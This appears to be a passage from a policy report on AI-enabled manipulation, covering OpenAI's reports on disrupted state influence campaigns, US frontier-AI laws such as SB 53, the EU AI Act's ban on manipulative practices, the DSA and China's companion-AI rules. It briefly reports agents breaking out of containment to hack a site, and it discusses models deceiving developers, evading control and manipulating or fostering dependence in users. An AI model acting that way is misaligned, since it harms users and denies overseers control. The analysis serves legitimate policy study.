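OpenAI has reported on covert influence operations since 2024. It looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges with a model (OpenAI, 2025). Three of its reports from 2026 show the results of this approach: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October). *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) give details of the October cases.

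| Operation | Uses of ChatGPT | Apparent reach | OpenAI's rating, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns from China on US technology policy | Short comments, cartoons and edited images | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| "International Burke Institute", from Russia | Social media posts promoting a supposed expert institute | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
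| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Improving articles, pitching them to editors and writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia | Internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio clips | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America | 5 |

Operators often reveal themselves through how they use ChatGPT. In the Chinese cases, they wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI blocks access from China. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Members of the other group asked ChatGPT to edit reports on how to keep fake accounts running without Facebook noticing.

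Operatives' use of ChatGPT for office paperwork has been especially revealing. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns not previously linked to Russia. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a similar case from February, in which ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports, which described a much wider effort to suppress dissent.

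Monitoring can also lead investigators from a few posts to a whole organisation. OpenAI's Burke Institute investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. No persuasion test before release could have found this, whereas monitoring identifies actual campaigns. OpenAI can also pass on what it learns. It shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

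### How OpenAI judges impact

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, from the American research institution Brookings. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread to real audiences. A category 2 operation uses several platforms, but there is little evidence that real people pick up its content. At category 3, there are some signs that they do. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2. Few operations have scored above 2 since, and the October 2026 cases were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact.

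Dark Clark shows what a high rating can involve. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied the claim. In Ecuador, fact-checkers addressed a false claim that the government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

The scale measures how far a message travels, not how many people it convinces. A denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but not that the public believed it. An operation that privately deceived a handful of ministers could do great damage and still get a low score. In an earlier case, OpenAI rated the public part of an operation at the low end of category 2 but had too little evidence to judge the impact of its covert part.

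Audience figures can be misleading too. In that case, an account with 17,000 followers showed signs of being an old account that had been hijacked and renamed. In October 2024, OpenAI placed an operation in category 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) revisited the operation, it was active again, but its main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025.

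OpenAI also assesses these cases itself, and sometimes it has a stake in them. The June report concerned campaigns against data centres and a related network that spread false claims about OpenAI. This does not make the findings wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had found no evidence of meaningful spread. But independent checks would be valuable, and they are difficult when OpenAI withholds details such as the names of the outlets that published the Iranian articles.

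### What monitoring misses

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's June report notes that the strategy behind China's "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI sees only part of even the operations it finds. It did not see its models produce most of Dark Clark's campaign content, and much of the material came from employees in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI might have seen much less if the operators had written reports to their superiors without its models. It also could not determine how the Burke Institute's Russian operators were connected to several people in Israel who appeared to represent the institute.

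Monitoring can be slow, too. The earliest article that OpenAI traced to the Iranian operation appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the company reported the operation. The Bolivian government had to deny the story about the water supply before OpenAI reported Dark Clark. A pre-release threshold is meant to apply before any such campaign begins, though it might not have stopped either of these.

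Dark Clark is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's view of current influence operations. It is the highest-rated campaign OpenAI has disrupted, and it relied on a front organisation, unwitting staff and planted rumours. A test of how well ChatGPT argues would have predicted little of its success. OpenAI said that both October operations resembled complex campaigns from before the AI age, and that AI made some of the work easier.

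The reports are much weaker evidence about future models. Nothing in them suggests that the operators had a model anywhere near the old critical level, so the reports don't show whether monitoring could contain one. They also concern people who set out to deceive others. If a chatbot gradually made its own users dependent on it, there would be no operator to ban or fake institute to expose.

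## US laws that define catastrophic risk without manipulation

OpenAI left persuasion out of its own policy, which it can change. California has made a similar exclusion in law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines by deaths, injuries and property damage from a short list of causes. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition. This approach implies that a law for the most capable models should cover countable harms, and that other laws should deal with influence over what people believe.

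### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

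- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A harm must therefore be big enough, happen in one incident and have a listed cause. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

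The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### An election, a market panic and a wave of self-harm

Suppose a foreign government uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts before a close election for governor, and its candidate wins. The harm doesn't count under the Act because nobody dies or loses property. The cause doesn't count either, because people are directing the model and lying to voters is not one of the listed crimes. Even if the campaign set off a riot that killed 60 people, it would probably fall outside the Act, since the model would have done nothing the Act lists.

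A market panic is a closer case. Someone might use a model to send millions of forged messages claiming that a large bank has run out of money. A $5 billion fall in the value of the bank's shares would not count, but any losses to depositors could, because the Act's definition of property includes intangible property. However, a person planned the panic, so it does not meet the condition about human oversight. Spreading a false rumour is also not theft unless whoever spreads it takes something from the people who believe it.

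The wave of self-harm comes closest to meeting the definition. If a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to hurt themselves, more than 50 could die, possibly with no human supervising the conversations. But the deaths would probably be spread over months and many conversations, so they would be hard to call a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that one faulty update was the incident. Even then, the cause would be a problem, because encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California and the Act doesn't list it. Someone might also argue that a chatbot that ignores its developer's safety rules is "evading control", but the phrase better fits a model that escapes supervision than one that gives terrible advice. California deals with companion chatbots in a separate law.

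SB 53 covers some manipulation, though it addresses deception of a model's developer more directly than deception of the public. The crimes it lists include "theft by false pretense", so it would cover a model that ran an investment scam by itself and took more than $1 billion, for example just over $1,000 from each of a million victims. A court would have to treat all those losses as one incident. The Act also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

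### Duties for the covered risks

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe any test. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

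With each new frontier model, the company publishes a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

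Most incidents count as critical only if they cause injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. This threshold can exclude even cyberattacks, which the Act covers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the Act. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake.

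The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, is at least willing to take a developer to court. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he sued OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

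### Whether a promise about manipulation is binding

SB 53 lets the state enforce the wording of a company's own safety framework, as an early dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model, released in February 2026, "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

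OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called its own wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Under SB 53, OpenAI could be fined if the attorney general reads that wording as the Midas Project does. Before the law, the dispute would have been only about whether the company had kept its word.

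The Act's definitions suggest that a developer isn't legally required to keep promises about manipulation that it makes in its framework. A company can be fined for breaking its "frontier AI framework", but the Act defines that as the company's protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A chapter on election interference is about a different kind of risk, so the company could argue that the chapter isn't legally part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document. The ban on misleading statements is similarly limited to statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework.

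The attorney general could reply that the Act tells courts to interpret it liberally, and that a company that publishes a single document to satisfy the law invites people to treat all of it as binding. OpenAI has published such a document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which responds to both SB 53 and the EU code, as CIO Dive reported, and has a section on manipulation. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy. The reading that favors companies still seems better, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk is explicit. But SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a company that lied to customers about its safeguards against manipulation could still face a claim under consumer-protection law.

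A developer worried about liability also has a reason to keep any promise about manipulation vague, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "take manipulation seriously". OpenAI's trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a fairly specific commitment.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same figures, causes and exclusions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois law's definition virtually identical to the other two. The three laws would therefore treat the election, the panic and the self-harm in much the same way.

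| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Manipulation listed as a risk | No | No | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

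A later bill brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended Act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay the office's costs.

Illinois's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the senate's version, the audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028. Auditors check whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. They could review everything the framework says about biological weapons and have no reason to review what it says about manipulation.

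No federal statute requires developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme applies only to models that reach a classified threshold for advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at manipulation but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

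Congress may replace the state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Meanwhile, California Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and strengthen the state's guardrails, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

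### Anthropic's proposal for a federal law

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law covering four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. It chose them because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its explanation of the list doesn't mention manipulation, but it expects the list to need adjusting as people learn more about what frontier models can do. Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's.

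The proposal would require more than SB 53 does. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It offers several options, including fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem.

A short list matters more in a law with these powers, because a regulator that can stop a release could use a vague category to keep a product off the market. If the regulator could only demand documents, a vague category would just add some paperwork for companies.

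Under Anthropic's proposal, Congress could override state law only on the specific functions that a strong federal regime covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks. States could therefore still pass their own rules on manipulative chatbots.

### The free-speech objection

SB 53's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but don't explain why manipulation is missing. An obvious legal reason is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which largely prevents the government from restricting speech because of its content, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and threats. Much of what worries people about manipulation is political argument, which gets the strongest protection.

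The First Amendment protects even some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. A state has much more power to punish lies told to get money than lies told to win votes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk happens to reflect the same distinction, since theft by false pretence is the only lie to the public that it includes.

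Adding a manipulation category to SB 53 could raise a free-speech problem, even though the law makes companies publish their methods and results and doesn't ban any speech. Courts are usually more lenient about duties to disclose plain facts about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish a threshold for harmful manipulation looks rather similar, because the company would have to say where acceptable persuasion ends.

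It is also unclear how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the companion app Character.AI as protected speech. The ruling offers less support for regulating influence operations, because a campaigner who uses a model to write leaflets has the same rights as one who uses a typewriter, and voters have an interest in being able to read the leaflets.

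The objection is therefore strong against a law that would block a model for being too persuasive. It is weaker against a law requiring companies to report, for example, how often a model persuaded volunteers to hand over money, because the state can already punish fraud and the report would not require anyone to judge a political opinion.

### Officials, measurement and focus

A manipulation category could also give officials dangerous discretion. To decide whether a model distorts beliefs, an agency must have some idea of what people would otherwise believe, and elected politicians have an interest in the answer. A government might judge a chatbot manipulative mainly because it criticised the government. Anthropic is concerned about overreach even for biological and cyber risks, and its suggested safeguards include making the agency go to court and preventing it from acting on its own assessment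 of a model's risk. These would help with manipulation too, but someone would still have to decide what counts as distortion.

Another reason for the narrow definition is that manipulation is harder to measure. Investigators can count deaths and add up repair bills, and a company facing a fine can dispute the total, but nobody can count distorted beliefs in the same way. This difference is smaller before a release, when a developer has to use proxy tests to estimate even the chance of 50 deaths. It is much larger for incident reports, which depend on knowing that something has gone wrong.

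There is also a case for limiting these laws to fewer risks. Good evaluators are scarce, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. Legislators have limited patience, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 showed that a frontier-AI bill can fail even without a category as contentious as manipulation.

### The case for covering manipulation

Several criticisms of OpenAI and of the EU code also apply to California's SB 53. WITNESS objected to letting companies choose which risks to assess, and SB 53 lets every company ignore manipulation. Courtney Radsch's concern about children is relevant to the self-harm case. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that a very persuasive model could talk people out of responding to the harm, a law that depends on people recognising an incident could fail when it is most needed.

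The single-incident condition is the hardest part of the definition to defend. The Act would cover a model that helped someone kill 51 people with a nerve agent, but not a chatbot that contributed to 600 suicides over a year. Supporters of the Act can argue that product laws suit gradual harms better, and they may be right about companion apps. But a law on companion apps won't make developers test general-purpose models for covert political persuasion before releasing them.

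Leaving manipulation out of SB 53 also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the Act as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act early may fix bad rules in place and those who wait may leave people exposed. The Act is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence about the risks that can inform later laws. If evidence on manipulation is thin, that is a much better reason to leave it out of a law that blocks models than out of one that exists largely to collect evidence.

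Adding manipulation to the Act's reporting duties would add little work for the largest developers, since those that have signed the EU code must already assess it. It might also achieve little, because companies set their own thresholds under SB 53, and one that disliked the new category could choose a threshold that no model would ever reach.

Legislators could instead make a smaller change, such as counting linked deaths within a year as one incident and adding the encouragement of suicide to the list of crimes. That would still affect speech, but not political speech.

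California's review process is unlikely to prompt either change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act in its yearly reports, which start in January 2028. The senate's version of the Illinois law gives the state's emergency management agency the same power from 2029.

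## Laws that regulate manipulative products and practices instead of models

The fourth position is that manipulation harms people in a particular product and setting, so the law should regulate whoever runs the product. The same model can power a patient language tutor and a companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving. Regulators can't distinguish the two by testing the model, because they differ in the instructions, features and prices their makers chose.

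Regulating products and practices also means legislators don't have to decide how persuasive a model may be. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that regulators from Brazil to California have come to prefer design rules to access bans because they find design rules easier to enforce. The laws vary widely. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, its Digital Services Act makes the largest online services assess their own risks, and China and California have rules for chatbots that people form relationships with.

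### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, divide it into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
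3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people do something they otherwise wouldn't.
4. This causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, for example through messages tailored to a person using their data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot with a cloned voice pretends to be a relative.

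The Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring intent, though the word seems to. The ban can apply even if a system learned to manipulate people from its training data or because human feedback rewarded it. Flattery is therefore easier to fit under Article 5 than under the EU code, where "strategic distortion" may not cover it. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against harm.

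The third condition comes largely from consumer law. Authorities ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, though they can consider a specific individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can build up over time. The Commission's examples include a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack, and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it and leads some towards suicide.

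Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies even if the system doesn't impair people's ability to make informed decisions, since these people may have less of that ability to begin with. The Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

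The harm condition excludes many practices from the ban. A companion app may use a human-like personality to keep people engaged if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban concerns harmful results, so it allows this even though many philosophers would call it manipulation. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

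### One companion app under the ban and under the model duty

Suppose a company builds a companion app on another developer's model. It instructs the app to sound hurt when users say goodbye and to offer to sell them virtual gifts when they seem sad. Some users spend thousands of euros and stop seeing their friends.

A developer that follows the EU code has to assess its model for manipulation before release. It meets this duty by doing the assessment properly, even if an app built on the model later harms people. Skipping the assessment probably breaks the law, whether or not anyone is harmed. The app's maker has no such duty, because it didn't develop the model.

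Under Article 5, an authority would start with the app. It would look at the instructions and the spending, and ask whether sad users would have bought the gifts without the pressure. The company couldn't reply that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, because the Act sets no acceptable level for a prohibited practice. But the authority would need a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The company could argue that these users were already isolated, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors it could not reasonably foresee.

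The ban can also apply to the developer if it sells its own chatbot. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, forbid banned uses in their contracts and act when they learn of misuse. These measures resemble some in the EU code. The ban doesn't require developers to define a measurable risk tier, use outside evaluators or report to the AI Office, so a regulator may know little about the product until somebody complains.

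### Why the ban fits election campaigns poorly

Microsoft cited Article 5 when it asked the code's drafters to take manipulation off the mandatory list. The argument is fairly good for companion apps but much weaker for a covert campaign before an election. Fake accounts could distort voting behaviour, but Article 5 also requires significant harm to somebody. The harms in the guidelines are to people's health, property and finances, and broader harm to society appears mainly as something that can accompany them. A voter who believes a lie and backs the wrong candidate may have suffered none of these harms. The ban also requires distorted behaviour, whereas distorted beliefs are enough under the EU code.

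The Commission points to other laws that partly address manipulation. The EU's regulation on political advertising, for instance, allows advertisers to target people online only with data those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. This constrains those who advertise openly, but is unlikely to stop someone who uses many fake accounts to pose as voters.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

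The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with elections more directly. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these services to assess systemic risks from their design and use. "Systemic risk" here means a risk to society from a very large online service, whether or not it uses AI. The risks include harm to civic discourse, elections, public security, minors and mental well-being.

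A company must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider its recommendation algorithms, its advertising, and deliberate manipulation of the service, including by automated accounts. Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) apply this duty to elections.

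For influence operations, these duties have a clear advantage over rules on models. A social network has to deal with coordinated fake accounts whether ChatGPT, a downloaded Chinese model or a team of students wrote their posts, and nobody has to show that a model was unusually persuasive.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that must carry out these assessments, classing it as a very large search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

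It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for some responses but not others. According to The Next Web, citing Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that the law's strongest duties do not address the chatbot's own risks, including emotional dependency and manipulative design.

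ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only part of ChatGPT's audience there. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that the chat function could also be covered, because Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems". This seems the more sensible reading, since the same model writes replies with and without search, often in one conversation. It would be odd to assess how it summarises a party's manifesto but ignore what it recommends later on. However, there is a precedent for the narrower reading, as the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

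The alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform. The Next Web points out that platforms have "safe harbour", meaning limited liability for what their users upload, so that label might have implied that OpenAI only hosts the text its model produces.

The Next Web also claims that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, but this goes too far because signatories of the EU code must at least consider risks to public mental health. They can still set that risk aside after considering it, so a narrow reading of the DSA would leave a gap.

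Even on the narrow reading, the designation exposes OpenAI to more outside scrutiny. It will have to pay for independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks. It must also assess its advertising system and publish a searchable record of advertisements. These advertising rules matter for manipulation because OpenAI announced in the summer that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, and earning money from advertisers gives it a motive to influence the chatbot's users.

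### What published assessments say about generative AI

OpenAI's duties under the designation haven't started yet, so the closest comparison is Google. MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025) reports that Google submitted a special assessment of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, before launching them in Europe. The Commission was still reviewing it in August 2025. Google (2025) also covered the launch in its yearly assessment. The duty therefore made a company assess a generative AI product in advance, but it applied because Google Search was already so large, and a start-up with the same product would not have had to do the assessment.

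The EU's first overview of systemic risks, from November 2025, described growing risks to minors and democratic processes, which Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) describes as "often worsened by generative AI". The overview drew partly on the platforms' own reports, which are weak evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the first round and found that most companies paid too little attention to platform design and were vague about their data and methods. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, sets benchmarks for elections and civic discourse, including whether companies attribute risks to misuse or to the structure of their services, and whether the effectiveness of their safeguards can be measured. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*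 (2026) argues that the European board behind the overview needs to examine companies' assessments more critically and use more outside research.

These complaints resemble criticisms of AI safety frameworks. In both cases, the company decides how to describe and measure the risk, and judges how well its own safeguards work. Applying the duty to products instead of models doesn't solve that problem.

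### China's rules on human-like AI

In late December 2025, China published draft rules on "anthropomorphic interactive AI", meaning products that communicate and think in human-like ways and engage with people emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the rules a significant expansion of China's AI governance, which had at first focused on AI's effect on online censorship. To address the newer concerns of addiction and psychological harm, the draft would bar providers from using emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health and from making dependence a design goal.

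Five Chinese government agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks the authorities had identified. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the final definition refers to "sustained emotional interactions". The word "sustained" probably excludes a bank's friendly customer service chatbot. General assistants are harder to place, since some people use them for spreadsheets and others talk to them every night.

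The draft required a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Techdatorom, 2025). Both figures are far below the DSA's 45 million, so the draft would have covered companion apps that the DSA does not cover. China Daily reports that the final measures also provide for security assessments, as well as requirements to file algorithms with the authorities and a "sandbox" platform for supervised testing. According to Latham & Watkins, some AI that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health must also go through expert review.

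The Chinese measures are in one respect better suited to addressing dependence than Article 5. They forbid companies to design for dependence, so an official can examine the design without first tracing a particular user's breakdown to it. But they also ban content that harms "national honor or national interests", so officials can use them against an AI companion that criticises the government. The measures also concern emotional relationships, so they don't fit an influence operation that posts short comments under news articles.

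### California's reports on companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires much less assessment. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

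The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise if a chatbot is making people miserable or if the operator has become better at noticing that they are. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required regular outside audits and figures on how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them. The final law requires neither. The figure on thoughts prompted by the chatbot would have been the most useful for detecting manipulation.

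### Open weights, developer interfaces and scattered campaigns

Laws on products work best where a known company runs a service that harms its own users. Regulators can demand the company's records, require design changes and impose fines without having to predict what a model might do. The Next Web notes that the Commission has used the DSA against Meta over addictive design aimed at children. This approach is more promising than a capability threshold for addressing dependence on chatbots, because the harm depends so much on the product.

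On paper, the AI Act's bans also cover people who misuse open-weight models. The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from the bans in Article 5. The Commission makes clear that the exemption for personal use doesn't protect criminals either. Someone who runs a cloned-voice scam from home is therefore breaking the AI Act as well as fraud laws. But scammers who run the model on their own computers are hard to find, because no provider holds any logs. Whoever published the weights can't recall them, so the last chance to act on the model itself is before its release, when a developer would assess it under the EU code.

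Developer interfaces, which let customers build a model into their own software, raise a similar problem. A political consultancy could use one to produce thousands of personalised messages without opening ChatGPT, and its private tool would never have 45 million users. The model's provider could notice the pattern and close the account. But the Commission says monitoring for banned uses must not become general monitoring of customers' activities, so detection depends heavily on what the provider chooses to look for.

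A company's duties also depend on how it offers its AI. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* finds shortcomings in both the AI Act and the DSA. It treats Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT as separate cases because Copilot is part of a search engine, Gemini is part of Google's wider services and ChatGPT is a standalone application, although a user who asks all three about an election would hardly notice the difference.

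Influence spread over many services is even harder to address. A campaign might draft its posts with one model, make images with another, and publish on five social networks and a fake news site. Each large network must assess its own part, but the smaller networks and the website don't have to assess anything, and no company has to assess the campaign as a whole. Rules on models would not fully solve this either, since the operator can switch models. They would help where hundreds of small apps run on the same model and it nudges all their users in the same direction, because the model's developer could find the cause with one test, while each app's maker would see only a few odd conversations.

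## Whether AI manipulation can cause harm on the scale of cyber and biological attacks

The EU code lists manipulation beside biological weapons and cyberattacks, while OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm. The argument that manipulation could be as severe as the other two has five premises:

1. AI models can shift what people believe.
2. These shifts change what people do.
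3. The changes add up across a population.
4. Defences, such as opposing campaigns and people's own scepticism, don't cancel them out.
5. The result is as bad as a major cyberattack or the release of a pathogen.

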